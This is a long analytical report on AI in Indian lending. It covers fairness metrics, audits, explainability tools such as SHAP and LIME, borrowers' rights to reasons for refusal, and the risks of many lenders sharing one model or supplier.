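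Whether the lender can satisfy both depends on why group B does worse. The model may rank group B's applicants as accurately as group A's but rate all of them as too risky. A more generous cut-off for group B might then admit 160 more good applicants and only 20 more bad ones, making the two columns identical. If instead the lender has little data on group B and the model ranks its members poorly, the lender might have to accept 80 more bad applicants to reach the same 160 good ones. Group B would then have 720 good loans and 120 bad ones, a default rate of 14.3 per cent. The lender would have given up predictive parity to achieve equal opportunity, and it would have to absorb the losses or charge somebody more.

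The measures also conflict when the groups differ in how many members would repay, even if the model is equally accurate for both. Let *p* be the share of a group who would repay, *t* the share of good applicants the model approves and *f* the share of bad applicants it approves. The default rate among approved loans is then

*f*(1 − *p*) / [*f*(1 − *p*) + *tp*].

If 800 in 1,000 members of group A would repay, and a lender approves 90 per cent of those who would repay and 30 per cent of those who would not, 7.7 per cent of its approved borrowers in that group default. If only 600 in 1,000 members of another group would repay, the same approval rates lead to 18.2 per cent defaulting. Good applicants in both groups have the same chance of a loan, but the default rates among approved borrowers differ. Somebody has to decide which of these two kinds of equality matters more. Swaminathan asked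 for fairness without choosing between them.

To check equal opportunity, a lender has to estimate how many of the people it refuses would have repaid. The most direct way is to lend small sums to a random sample of them. In the invented example, about 36 in every 100 people refused from group A would repay, against 60 from group B, so the lender would quickly see the unfairness. The test costs money because many of the loans would go bad. The lender must also know which group each person belongs to, so it cannot compare castes or religions if it has no record or estimate of them.

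### What tests of lending models have found

Lendingkart, an Indian company that makes mostly unsecured loans to small businesses, uses an AI-based credit model. Women's World Banking, a non-profit organisation, and the University of Zurich audited the model for gender bias. They found that women were about as likely as men to get a loan and received similar scores, and that gender had almost no effect on loan size or interest rate (Kelly, 2022, *In a world of gender bias, Lendingkart's AI-based credit model stands apart*).

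Men and women also repaid Lendingkart at the same rate. In the wider market, Kelly notes, about 7 per cent of men's loans went bad, compared with 4 per cent of women's. Such a gap can mean that lenders demand more of women and approve only the safest, although women may simply be more reliable borrowers. Equal repayment can also hide unfairness, as the invented example shows, but the Lendingkart auditors also estimated how refused applicants would have performed. The result is encouraging, but the auditors worked with the lender, and the published account does not say how many applications they examined.

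Few women had applied to Lendingkart, and a fair model can't help people who never apply. *Discrimination Expectations in the Credit Market* (Fiorin, Hall and Kanz, 2025) reports a representative survey which found that Indians believe discrimination by gender, caste and religion is widespread in lending. Some people who expect to be refused probably don't apply.

A critic quoted by the news site Context said Indian credit scoring systems grant loans more often to men than to women. Satyam Kumar, of a fintech lobby group, replied in the same report that lenders regularly audit their processes to rule out discrimination by gender or religion. But most institutions using AI reported no such checks in the RBI's 2025 survey, which gives some reason to doubt that this was general practice.

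Lenders may sometimes treat women more fairly by using gender than by ignoring it. USAID (2024) found that, for people with little or no credit history, separate credit models for men and women could widen women's access without worsening the lender's results. This makes sense if the same behaviour means different things in the two groups, as with the shopkeepers' cash withdrawals. But lenders would then be scoring men and women differently on purpose, and in some countries discrimination law discourages them from using gender at all.

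Researchers have recently begun testing language models, the technology behind chatbots, as loan officers. *Social Group Bias in AI Finance* (2025) gave several freely available models loan applications that were identical except for the applicant's indicated race. On average, the models were less likely to approve minority applicants or offered them worse terms, and the gaps were larger than those in historical lending data. A correction method reduced the average gap in terms between white and Black applicants by about a third, and by up to 70 per cent in the worst cases.

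*Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026) reached a different result with Gemma-3-12B-IT, a Google model that anyone can download. The researchers gave it mortgage applications with varying credit scores and typically Black or White names. Approval rates rose with the credit score and were almost the same for both sets of names. The paper nevertheless reports latent bias in the model, which might affect decisions if a lender changed the instructions or trained the model further. An earlier version of Gemma, without the final training to follow instructions, approved every application regardless of risk, so it treated both groups equally but was useless to a lender.

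The two tests provide little evidence about Indian lending today. Both use American racial categories, and *Social Group Bias in AI Finance* acknowledges that lenders do not normally let a language model make the decision. The results are more relevant to a bank that asks a model to summarise applications or recommend an answer, because a biased summary could influence the officer who reads it.

### The human alternative

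Any bias in a model has to be compared with the bias of the people who would otherwise decide. The Center for Financial Inclusion's *The Stories Algorithms Tell* (2021) describes audits in India in which researchers posed as customers and found that individual bank staff strongly influenced who got access to financial services, even where the rules gave them no discretion. It also cites an American study in which fintech algorithms discriminated 40 per cent less than loan officers.

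The best Indian comparison comes from Faircent, an online platform where individuals lend their own money to strangers. In *How Costly Are Cultural Biases?*, D'Acunto, Jain and colleagues (2021) followed lenders who first chose borrowers themselves and later used an automated tool that proposed borrowers without information on their religion or caste. Before using it, Hindu lenders favoured Hindus and Muslim lenders favoured Muslims. Lenders, including Shudras themselves, also avoided borrowers who were Shudras, the lowest of the four traditional Hindu castes, especially when they could easily guess a borrower's caste from clues such as surname, location and occupation.

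Once lenders used the tool, the religious mix of their borrowers matched that of the platform as a whole, and the share of Shudras rose substantially. Lenders rarely overrode its suggestions. According to the published version, *How costly are cultural biases?* (2023), lenders' preferences had cost them money when they chose alone, with 8 per cent more defaults and returns 7.3 percentage points lower.

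The Faircent study has limits. One of the researchers worked for the platform, which also screened borrowers before lenders saw them. The tool could not undo any bias in that screening. Fewer than 0.5 per cent of borrowers were Dalits, too few to test how lenders treated them. Dalits may have been excluded mainly before they reached the platform.

Loan officers who favour their own community can still make good loans. *Cultural Proximity and Loan Outcomes* studied an Indian bank that rotated its officers, so chance largely determined which officer a borrower dealt with. Officers lent more to people of their own religion and caste and asked them for less collateral. These borrowers also repaid better, even after an officer from another group took over. This is probably because officers could judge people from their own community more accurately, whereas Faircent's lenders were choosing strangers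 on a screen. A bank that replaces its officers with a model therefore loses some useful knowledge along with the favouritism. The change may still help borrowers whose branch has no officer from their community.

Evidence from Peru suggests that automation can help women. *Does Automatic Loan Approval Reduce Gender Bias in SME Lending?* (Arraiz, Bruhn and Ruiz-Ortega, 2026) studied 1,883 small firms that applied to a large bank in 2012 and 2013. The owners used a tablet to answer questions about their personality, skills and attitudes. If an owner scored above a threshold, the bank automatically offered a loan and based its size on the score. Loan officers assessed everyone else. The study compared men and women just above and just below the threshold, where applicants should otherwise be much alike.

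Below the threshold, women were as likely as men to receive an offer, but they were 18 per cent less likely to take out a loan and borrowed 61 per cent less, which suggests that officers offered them worse terms. Above it, the researchers found no statistically significant gap and no sign of more defaults. The questionnaire may explain part of this success, because its developers built the score from borrowers' answers and later results rather than from a bank's past approvals. A model trained on an Indian bank's old decisions would lack that advantage.

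### Lighter checks for small loans

If models can reach excluded people and are often fairer than officers, then rules that discourage their use also do harm. Much of the cost of checking a model does not depend on the number or size of the loans. Suppose validation and monitoring cost ₹5 million a year. A lender that makes a million loans pays ₹5 per loan. One that makes 10,000 loans of ₹20,000 pays ₹500 per loan, or 2.5 per cent of the money it lends, and may decide not to serve these customers. Sankar similarly said that overly rigid rules could leave AI to the largest players.

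The FREE-AI committee accepted this argument. In Recommendation 7, it asks regulators to lower compliance expectations "as far as is possible" for AI that brings underserved people into finance, while keeping basic safeguards. The RBI report gives loans under ₹1 lakh (₹100,000) as an example and says that current expectations on model validation can deter lenders. It cites basic savings accounts as a precedent, since the RBI simplified identity checks so that poorer people could open them. Under the committee's conditions, lenders must be able to explain decisions well enough to show that they do not discriminate, directly or indirectly, and regulators must guard against predatory lending and hidden charges.

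One good reason to be wary of the proposal is that the same report classes credit underwriting as a high-risk use of AI. The savings account is also an imperfect precedent, because a badly judged loan, unlike a basic account, can leave the customer in debt. And while a ₹1 lakh loan is small for a bank, it is more than two and a half months' pay for the average customer in the phone-data study.

Loan size is a poor test of inclusion. The average loan in that study was only ₹22,174, so most of that lender's business would probably qualify for lighter treatment, even though its typical customer was a salaried person with a good income by Indian standards. A test based on the borrower, such as whether they have had formal credit before, would fit the committee's purpose better.

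The most serious problem is that models are likely to be least accurate for the people the proposal is meant to help, because lenders have the least data on them. As the invented example shows, good default figures would not reveal these errors. A lender excused from validation might therefore discriminate indirectly without knowing it, and so break the committee's condition. According to Retail Banker International, Malhotra told banks in August that fairness is "a design requirement" and not a compliance checkbox. That is hard to reconcile with exempting the loans where unfairness is most likely.

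The two positions are easier to reconcile if small lenders get relief from paperwork but not from testing. A small lender could file a shorter model document, or share the cost of independent validation with others. It would still compare approvals and refusals across groups, lend to a few of the people its model rejects, and give those it refuses a reason they can challenge.

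## What explanation can a bank give when a model refuses a customer?

An applicant can challenge a refusal properly only if the lender gives a reason for it. Swaminathan wanted institutions to be able to give a reason whenever they refuse a loan, freeze an account or wrongly flag a payment. The RBI committee's FREE-AI report had already made "Understandable by Design" one of its seven principles. A lender can find the reason by inspecting a simple model, but with a complicated one it has to run a second program that estimates the reason, and the estimate can be wrong. Few Indian institutions using AI had such a program in early 2025.

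### Why some models are opaque

The traditional credit model is a *scorecard*, which adds up points. Suppose a lender starts every applicant at 680 points, takes off 60 for a missed payment in the past year and 50 for an account less than a year old, and refuses anyone below 600. An applicant with both problems has 570 points. Any employee can see why the lender refused and what would have changed the result. A missed payment lowers any applicant's score by 60 points.

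In a more complicated model, how much a missed payment counts against an applicant depends on the other data. It might matter far more for someone who recently opened an account than for someone with ten years of steady income. One common method averages the results of several hundred decision trees, each a series of yes-or-no questions. A person can follow one tree but not hundreds together. A neural network, which passes the data through layers of calculations, is even harder to follow because few of its internal numbers correspond to anything a loan officer would recognise.

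*Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves the world's central banks, distinguishes interpretable models from explainable ones, which people often confuse. A model is *interpretable* if a person can understand its inner workings, and *explainable* if someone can give a person reasons for its output. Every interpretable model is explainable, but a lender can also offer some explanation of a model whose workings nobody can follow. Both qualities are matters of degree. The paper cites research suggesting that people can grasp only about seven rules at once, so a decision tree with 200 branches is interpretable mainly in theory.

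Contracts can make a model opaque too. In a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, which Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite, half of the firms only partly understood the AI they used, because they had bought it from someone else. Such a lender might not know why it refuses people even if the model is a simple scorecard.

Swaminathan named three audiences. Customers need a *local* explanation of one decision, while managers and supervisors mostly need a *global* explanation of how the model behaves across all applicants. The best-known tool can produce both kinds.

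### Dividing up a refusal with SHAP

*SHAP* (Shapley additive explanations) is named after Lloyd Shapley, a game theorist who worked out a way to divide a joint gain among the players who produced it. In a credit model, SHAP treats the data items as the players and divides the difference between one applicant's score and a typical score among them.

In this invented case, a model gives each applicant an approval score between 0 and 1, and the lender refuses anyone below 0.55. A typical applicant scores 0.70. The refused applicant, who has missed a payment and has a short account history, scores 0.20. The software also runs the model on two altered applications to divide the 0.50 difference between the two problems. The score is 0.50 with only the missed payment and 0.60 with only the short history.

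The software then starts from the typical applicant, adds the problems one at a time and records how far the score drops at each step. Each drop depends on which problem comes first, so the software tries both orders and averages the drops for each problem.

| Order | Missed payment | Short history | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payment first | 0.50 − 0.70 = −0.20 | 0.20 − 0.50 = −0.30 | −0.50 |
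| Short history first | 0.20 − 0.60 = −0.40 | 0.60 − 0.70 = −0.10 | −0.50 |
| Average | −0.30 | −0.20 | −0.50 |

SHAP therefore attributes −0.30 to the missed payment and −0.20 to the short history. Its attributions always add up to the whole difference, which is much of the method's appeal.

With *n* data items, the contribution of item *i* is

*φᵢ* = Σ [*s*!(*n* − *s* − 1)! / *n*!] × [*v*(*S* and *i*) − *v*(*S*)].

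*S* is a set of other items that the software has already added, *s* is the number of items in *S*, and *v* is the model's score with those items in place. The sum covers every possible *S*. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly those items come before *i*, which is always one half when there are two items in total. Twenty items have more than a million combinations, so the software usually estimates the answer from a sample or uses a shortcut suited to the type of model.

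A lender can put these figures into a sentence for the customer. In an insurance example from Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, a driver learns that driving history had a 40 per cent impact on the premium, vehicle type 30 per cent and location 20 per cent. In the invented case, the lender would attribute 60 per cent of the fall to the missed payment and 40 per cent to the short history.

That sentence is correct but could mislead the applicant. On their own, the two problems lower the score by 0.20 and 0.10. The model deducts another 0.20 when both are present, and SHAP splits that deduction equally between them. An applicant told that short history made up 40 per cent of the problem might sensibly wait a year and apply again. If the missed payment still counted, the score would be 0.50 and the lender would refuse again. Without the missed payment, the score would be 0.60 and the applicant would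 get the loan even with a short history. SHAP measures how much each item contributed to the score, not what the applicant would have to change.

For managers, the software can average the size of each item's contribution over thousands of applicants. If the make of an applicant's phone affects scores more than the repayment record does, the risk team should find out why. The averages don't show whether the predictions are right. If a model is consistently wrong about shopkeepers, SHAP will still show how much each item contributed to their scores.

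### Nearby applicants and "approved if"

*LIME* (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) makes many slightly altered copies of an application and runs the model on each. It then fits a simple formula to the results, giving most weight to the copies closest to the original. The formula might show that, for people much like this applicant, each extra ₹1,000 of monthly income raises the score by 0.01. It describes the model only for similar applicants and may be badly wrong for a richer or older one.

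A *counterfactual explanation* gives the smallest change that would have reversed the decision. *Managing explanations* gives the example of a mortgage that the lender would have approved if the applicant's average debt had been 15 per cent lower. In the invented case, the lender would have approved the loan if there had been no missed payment. The paper suggests that such explanations may suit ordinary customers better than technical ones, and they answer the question most customers probably have.

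Counterfactuals also have practical problems. A refusal usually has more than one, and someone has to decide whether ₹5,000 more income is a smaller change than six more months of account history. Some are useless to the applicant, such as being ten years older. A lender may also retrain its model before the customer makes the change, and then refuse someone who did what the letter suggested. A careful lender would therefore describe the counterfactual as an account of the past decision, without implying a promise of approval.

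### How a reason can be wrong

SHAP's explanation depends on the *baseline*, the applicant or group that the software uses for comparison. The invented case used a typical applicant with a clean record and a long history. If the lender instead compares the applicant with other newcomers, who also have short histories, the baseline score is 0.60 and SHAP attributes the whole fall of 0.40 to the missed payment. If the lender compares the applicant with people who have also missed a payment, the baseline score is 0.50 and SHAP attributes the whole fall of 0.30 to the short history.

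The main reason has changed from the missed payment to the short history, even though the model, the applicant and the decision are the same and the arithmetic is correct each time. A lender could use the last comparison to write a technically accurate letter that leaves out the problem the applicant most needs to fix. Whoever validates the tool should therefore check the baseline as well as the software, and the lender should use the same baseline for similar applicants.

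LIME has a similar weakness, because someone has to choose how far to alter the data. Suppose a model adds 0.2 to the score of anyone who earns at least ₹30,000 a month, and the applicant earns ₹25,000. If LIME varies income by up to ₹2,000, none of the altered copies reaches ₹30,000, and income appears not to matter. If it varies income by up to ₹10,000, some copies do, and income appears important. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues also report that small changes in the input data can produce drastically different explanations. Two nearly identical applicants could receive different reasons for the same refusal.

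When SHAP and LIME disagree, the lender has no agreed way to choose between them, because, as the BIS paper notes, there is no universally accepted measure of whether an explanation is correct or complete. Some disagreement is harmless, since the tools measure slightly different things. It becomes a problem when the lender has to choose one explanation for a letter and may prefer the one that is easiest to defend. If the customer contests the refusal, the explanation becomes part of a dispute, and the paper cites research that found these tools poorly suited to disputes because they are ambiguous, open to manipulation and unable to give a single true reason.

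Some explanations are plausible but do not reflect the model that made the decision. A lender might fit a simple model that imitates the complicated one and use it to explain refusals. If the two agree on 95 per cent of 100,000 refusals, 5,000 people will receive a reason from a model that would have approved them. Even when both models refuse an applicant, their reasons may differ. The complicated model might rely on the applicant's district, while the simple one relies on income because income tends to vary with district. "Insufficient income" would sound reasonable to the applicant, the branch manager and perhaps the examiner, but it would hide the use of district, which may be a proxy for caste.

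An imperfect reason can still be useful if it points to a specific record. A customer who learns that a missed payment in June counted heavily can check whether it happened and ask the credit bureau to correct a mistake. The date and the name of the earlier lender matter more for this than whether the missed payment contributed −0.30 or −0.40. A reason such as "did not meet our internal criteria" gives the customer nothing to check.

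The same goes for frozen accounts and flagged payments, but there the bank has a good reason not to reveal the exact pattern that triggers an alert, because criminals would learn how to avoid it. It can usually still tell the customer which transaction was flagged and the type of concern, for example that another bank had reported the sender's account for fraud. An honest customer can then send an invoice to show what the payment was for.

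### Language models

Language models make refusals even harder to explain. They have billions of internal numbers, and their developers often disclose little about the training data. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues also point out that these models normally choose each word partly at random, so the same input can produce different outputs. If a bank ran one application ten times and got eight refusals and two approvals, an explanation of any single run would leave out the most important fact, that chance helped decide the outcome. The bank can reduce the randomness, but the model's size and the limited information about its training data would still make its decisions hard to explain.

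A model can produce a fluent explanation of a refusal in the customer's language, but nothing guarantees that the explanation describes the calculation behind the recommendation. The model generates it in the same way as any other text, so a model influenced by an applicant's surname could produce a plausible paragraph about income. The Monetary Authority of Singapore, whose 2024 work the BIS paper cites, found a general lack of established methods for explaining the outputs of generative AI or assessing their fairness.

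A bank can avoid much of the difficulty by giving a language model a narrower job. The model might extract income figures from a bank statement, which an employee can check against the original, and the bank could then use a scorecard to make the decision. The model might also put the scorecard's reasons into plain Tamil or Hindi. In both cases the bank can trace the reason for a refusal without relying on the model's own explanation.

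### Should lenders use only interpretable models?

Since estimated reasons are unreliable, some researchers would use interpretable models instead for high-stakes decisions. The best-known advocate is the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, whose 2019 work the BIS paper cites when discussing the unfaithfulness of SHAP and LIME. An interpretable model is its own explanation, so the two cannot disagree. Staff can also notice absurd rules before they do harm. Someone reading a scorecard will probably object if it gives people points for having more unpaid debt, but the same mistake could go unnoticed for years in a model with 500 decision trees.

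Interpretable models may predict less well, however. A less accurate model refuses more people who would have repaid, approves more who will default, or both. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues conclude that regulators may need to accept some loss of explainability in return for better performance, provided that firms assess the risks and add safeguards. CDBF, a Swiss publisher of commentary on banking law, goes further in its account of the paper, saying that applying existing rules strictly would in effect prohibit the most advanced models and deprive banks of potentially better tools.

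The accuracy lost by using a simpler model depends on the data. The 2020 phone-data study of an Indian app-based lender gives a rough measure. Averaging many decision trees produced an AUC about 0.11 higher than a simpler statistical model, even though the simpler model had call logs as additional data. That large improvement came with the kind of messy data that might help borrowers with little credit history. With the credit score alone, averaging trees did no better, because a single number gave the method almost nothing to combine.

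The gap of 0.11 probably overstates what a lender would lose by insisting on interpretability, because a basic statistical formula is not the best interpretable model available. A *generalised additive model* fits a separate curve to each data item and adds up the results. It can capture that an extra ₹5,000 a month matters more to someone earning ₹15,000 than to someone earning ₹100,000, and anyone can look at the curve. In a 2025 study cited in the BIS paper, Alonso-Robisco and colleagues propose constraining a model's internal logic during training to improve both its credit predictions and its interpretability. Such a constraint might prevent the score from falling when income rises and everything else stays the same.

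A lender can fit both kinds of model to its own past loans and compare their accuracy on loans left out of the fitting, without settling the general argument. If the complicated model is barely better, the lender has little reason to accept its worse explanations. If it is much better, the lender has to weigh accuracy against explanation, and the people it would otherwise wrongly refuse have an interest in that decision too. It seems reasonable to expect a lender to make this comparison before using an opaque model to refuse anyone.

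A bank could also combine a simple model with a complex one. The International Association of Insurance Supervisors, in guidance summarised by Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, suggests that insurers could use complex AI only to challenge and fine-tune traditional models. A bank could do this by studying the applicants on whom its scorecard and a complex model disagree, and adding a readable rule where the scorecard is wrong. Or it could let the complex model approve people whom the scorecard would refuse, but not refuse anyone the scorecard would approve. Everyone the bank refused would then have failed the scorecard, which the bank can explain. The bank would still need to check that the extra approvals did not go mainly to one group.

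### What Indian rules entitle a borrower to know

Some Indian borrowers already have a right to be told why a lender rejected them, whether or not it used AI. This right is clearest at small finance banks, which hold a licence designed for serving small borrowers and savers. In conduct Directions updated on 1 October 2026, the Reserve Bank of India (2025) requires these banks to state in writing the main reason or reasons for rejecting a loan application. The duty covers loans of every type and size, including credit cards.

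A bank must give the reasons that, "in the opinion of" the bank "after due consideration", led to the rejection. This wording suits a loan officer's assessment of an application better than a model's output. The bank does not have to disclose that it used a model, reveal the score or say what would have changed the result, and the rule sets no test of whether the stated reason accurately reflects how the model produced its result. A bank that relied on an unstable explanation tool might well comply. A bank that wrote only "low internal score" would have a weaker claim to have complied, since that restates the decision, though the rule does not expressly forbid it.

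The same Directions bar small finance banks from discriminating by sex, caste or religion in lending. A letter of reasons will rarely expose such discrimination, because the applicant cannot see how the bank treated similar people from other groups. Banks must also have someone at least one level higher hear disputes about staff decisions, but the rule does not make clear who should hear disputes about a model's decisions.

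Commercial banks, including the country's largest lenders, have separate conduct Directions, updated on 1 July 2026 according to the Reserve Bank of India's *Master Directions* list. The banks' own codes contain similar commitments. Axis Bank promises written reasons within one month if it rejects an application, and Bandhan Bank's *Fair Practices Code of Lenders* (2025) promises the main reason or reasons. A 2025 Reserve Bank of India draft for national development lenders also required the main reasons in writing.

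Customers appear to have a weaker right to an explanation at NBFCs, judging by the draft conduct Directions that the Reserve Bank of India (2025) published for comment. An NBFC would have to acknowledge each application and, preferably, state how long a decision would take, but its fair practices code would not have to promise reasons for a refusal. It would have to disclose how it grades risk and why it charges some categories of borrower more than others, so a borrower charged a high rate could learn more than a rejected applicant. The Reserve Bank of India (2025) issued final Directions for NBFCs on 28 November 2025, and those determine what a customer can demand today, rather than the draft. The draft's omission is still notable because NBFCs took up automated lending early.

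People who apply through an app have some further protections. The Reserve Bank of India's (2025) digital lending rules for commercial banks, also updated on 1 October 2026, cover apps that match a borrower with several lenders. The app must show all matching offers and name the lenders that did not match. It must treat similar borrowers consistently, and its operator must document the matching method and any changes to it. The customer protection provisions do not require the app to show why a lender did not match. It is also unclear whether a failed match counts as a rejected application, which would trigger a bank's ordinary duty to give reasons. If it does not, a model could screen someone out before that duty applies.

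A borrower who is unhappy with the bank or the app can complain to the bank, which remains responsible for what the app's operator does. If the bank rejects the complaint, gives an unsatisfactory reply or does not answer within 30 days, the borrower can go to the RBI's ombudsman. But a borrower who was not given a specific reason for the refusal may have little to put in the complaint.

In January 2025 the RBI told lenders not to reject first-time borrowers merely because they have no credit history, as The Federal's *No credit history?* reports. A model can break this rule without anyone intending it if it gives a missing credit score so much weight that nothing else in the application can make up for it. A lender can test for this by improving every other item in applications from people with no credit history and checking whether the model ever approves them.

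## How can one faulty model or supplier affect many lenders at once?

A model that gives too much weight to a missing credit score will reject first-time borrowers at every branch of the bank that uses it. If other lenders have bought the same model, they will reject those borrowers too. Both problems fall under Swaminathan's fourth concern, which covers shared models, datasets, suppliers and infrastructure.

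### One error, every customer

Suppose a loan officer decides 500 applications a year, and a flaw in their judgment causes one extra wrong refusal in every hundred. Five people a year miss out on loans they should have received. A model with the same flaw, used on a million applications, would wrongly refuse 10,000. The officer's mistake is also easier to notice because colleagues in other branches judge similar customers differently, whereas a single model repeats the same mistake in every branch.

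Scale also makes errors easier to fix. A bank can correct a model for all its branches with one change, which is much quicker than retraining thousands of officers. It can also rerun old applications and invite back the people it should have accepted, but only if it kept the data and the model version. Few Indian institutions using AI kept such records in early 2025.

A model can be faulty from the start. The RBI committee's FREE-AI report lists unrepresentative data, flawed design, badly set weights and faulty implementation as causes. An implementation error can be as simple as recording a blank income box as zero. If an app lets applicants leave that box empty, the model will treat them as having no income, however good its formula is.

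A lender can also misuse a sound model. A model trained on salaried workers in cities, who are paid every month, may wrongly classify a farmer with two harvests a year as being in financial trouble. Models can also drift, becoming less accurate even though nobody has changed them. The FREE-AI report gives the example of a fraud detector that drifts until it blocks honest payments or lets fraud through. It adds that banks may use AI to monitor their other models, in which case a failure in the monitor could affect every model that depends on it.

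### Five lenders and one borrower

In a hypothetical example, five lenders each wrongly refuse 20 per cent of sound borrowers. If their errors are independent, the chance that all five refuse a particular sound borrower is 0.2 to the power of five, or 0.032 per cent. If all five use the same model, they make the same mistakes, and the chance is 20 per cent.

| What the lenders share | Sound borrowers refused by all five | Out of 100,000 |
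|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.032% | 32 |
| Three share a model, two have their own | 0.8% | 800 |
| Separate models, but the same false records for 5% of borrowers | About 5% | About 5,000 |
| One model | 20% | 20,000 |

Real lenders are not fully independent, so they fall somewhere between the top and bottom rows. They often use the same credit bureau's records, and their models may have been trained on data from the same boom or downturn. The third row covers the case where a false record, such as a default that never happened, leads every model to refuse the borrower. Having five different models then gives little protection, because they all use the same false record.

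In every row, each lender wrongly refuses 20,000 of the 100,000 borrowers, so a lender can't tell which row applies by checking its own model, however carefully. In practice, only a regulator or a credit bureau can tell, because they can compare decisions or suppliers across lenders.

### Research on shared algorithms

Researchers call the use of one algorithm by many decision-makers *algorithmic monoculture*, after the farming practice of growing a single crop. Most of their work is about hiring. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022), by Rishi Bommasani and colleagues, proposes that the same people will lose out more often when companies' systems share components. It also notes that human recruiters with the same prejudices already reject similar people.

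Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that a shared algorithm can make decisions worse overall even if it is more accurate than what each firm would use alone. Suppose two firms each hire one person, and the first takes the top name on a shared list. The second must then settle for the runner-up. If it had made its own list, even a slightly less accurate one, it could probably have hired its own first choice, who may be a better hire than the runner-up on the shared list. Each firm still gains by choosing the shared algorithm, so they may all adopt it and end up worse off.

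Raghavan later co-wrote the main defence of shared algorithms, *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026). He and Hedden point out that the loss in the 2021 result is modest and arises only under particular conditions. They also cite later work showing that, if firms can choose between shared and independent sources of information, the overall outcome is always at least half as good as the best possible one, and usually well above half.

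Hedden and Raghavan's main argument is that if there are 90 jobs and 100 candidates, ten people go without a job whether the firms use one algorithm or 90. They think lending is roughly similar because lenders have a limited amount of money to lend. The comparison fits a lender that has more good applicants than funds. It fits less well if lenders approve everyone below a risk cut-off, as in the five-lender example, because a shared error then reduces the number of loans. Hedden and Raghavan accept that a fixed cut-off has this effect, but they see no reason to expect it in hiring.

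Hedden and Raghavan are more persuaded by another objection, that users of a shared algorithm may stop learning. They simulated people who repeatedly chose between two options, always taking the one with the better record so far. Groups that kept their records separate identified the better option more often than one group that pooled everything. In lending, a few early loans to beekeepers might go bad by chance. Lenders sharing a model could then stop lending to beekeepers for good, whereas lenders using separate models would have had different early results.

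### What surveys have measured

The best figures on AI suppliers come from the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), the fourth in a series of surveys run with the Financial Conduct Authority. Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026) reports that third parties supplied 39 per cent of firms' AI systems and 53 per cent of those they considered highly material. The three largest cloud and computing providers accounted for 79 per cent of the supplier relationships that firms reported, and the three largest providers of access to AI models for 54 per cent. Firms described many of their cloud providers as critical and hard to replace, but only a minority had tested a plan for leaving.

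Dependence on outside AI suppliers appears to be growing. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates national financial authorities, reported in October 2025 that third parties had supplied 17 per cent of British firms' AI uses in 2022 and 33 per cent in 2024. The three largest model providers' share rose from 18 to 44 per cent over the same period. The trend up to 2026 is less certain because the mix of firms and some of the survey questions changed, as Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) notes. Most of the detailed 2026 results also come from only 105 firms.

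These shares count relationships, so they don't show how many customers a failure would affect. They are also of little use for judging credit scoring. The FSB found that dependence on a few suppliers was more common in generative AI than in other machine learning, and Indian lenders were keeping generative AI away from important decisions when the RBI surveyed them. The RBI found that 35 per cent of respondents used the public cloud, but it did not break this down by provider.

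A lender may not know which suppliers it shares with its rivals. It might buy a chatbot, a fraud detector and a document reader from three companies that all rent computers from the same cloud provider. The FSB divides the supply chain for generative AI into chips, cloud computing, training data, pre-trained models and applications. It considers chips the most concentrated layer, and most lenders depend on chipmakers only through the cloud.

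An outage at a shared supplier is at least obvious. Loan applications stop, staff notice within minutes, and the bank can process urgent cases by hand. There is some evidence that outages affect many users together. The FSB cites a working paper by Cheng, Lin and Zhao that found links between ChatGPT outages and changes in trading volume, price swings and the gap between buying and selling prices. That study was about investors losing a research tool, so its findings may not apply to banks that can't assess borrowers.

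A faulty update is harder to notice. The FSB's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a June draft, warns that suppliers may change the model behind a product without adequate notice, and that returning to the old version can be difficult or impossible. (The FSB published the final guidance on 15 October, according to CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI*.) Suppose a supplier updates software that reads bank statements, and the new version misreads one bank's date format. Every lender that uses the software will calculate the wrong income for that bank's customers, even if the lenders use different credit models.

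Members of the AI Consortium, a British panel of officials and firms, raised the same problem in February. The *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) record their concern that firms have little control over suppliers' updates, which often come at short notice. Some members also thought that firms with shared dependencies could fail together even if their underlying models differ.

### Herding and a credit squeeze

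Much less evidence supports the larger fear that similar models will make lenders or traders all act alike in a crisis. The FREE-AI report describes how this could happen in credit. In a sudden downturn, models that rely on past patterns misjudge borrowers' risk, and lenders abruptly cut back on lending. If many of them do so in the same week, a sound business that planned to replace one loan with another may find no lender and default. That default enters the data and makes similar businesses look riskier.

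Human bankers also cut lending in bad times, and nobody has measured how much worse shared models would make these cuts. The FSB said in 2025 that there was little empirical evidence of AI-driven correlations affecting markets. That is only mildly reassuring, because few of the authorities it surveyed collected data on the subject. It suggested that authorities count how many institutions use each popular pre-trained model and data source, which would at least show where lenders are exposed to the same fault.

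The FREE-AI report's historical example is the 2010 "flash crash", when automated trading contributed to a fall that wiped nearly $1 trillion off market values within minutes. The crash is a weak precedent for lending because trading programs react to one another's orders within fractions of a second, while credit models mostly affect one another through defaults, which take months to appear. A regulator would therefore have more time to notice and respond to a problem in lending.

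### The case for sharing

A shared model may be more accurate than the separate models it replaces. Suppose the five lenders replaced their models with one that wrongly refuses only 5 per cent of sound borrowers. For a sound borrower who applies to a single lender, the risk of refusal would fall from 20 to 5 per cent. Someone willing to apply to two lenders would do slightly better with the separate models if their errors were independent, because only 4 per cent of sound borrowers would be refused both times. The benefit of variety therefore goes to people with the time and knowledge to try several lenders, and it shrinks if the lenders make similar mistakes.

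Variety also makes it easier for people who should not get a loan to get one. If each of five independent lenders wrongly approves 20 per cent of bad risks, 67 per cent of such applicants will find a willing lender, compared with 20 per cent if all five share one model. Some of the extra loans would leave borrowers with debts they can't repay.

Small lenders often have no realistic alternative to a shared model. *Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023), which is critical of monoculture, cites the cost of building automated systems as one reason for it. The FSB says that, for generative AI, the choice is often between an outside model and none. In some countries, small institutions work with AI companies to develop credit scoring tools. A co-operative bank that refused would probably keep its present methods, which may exclude more people than the shared model would.

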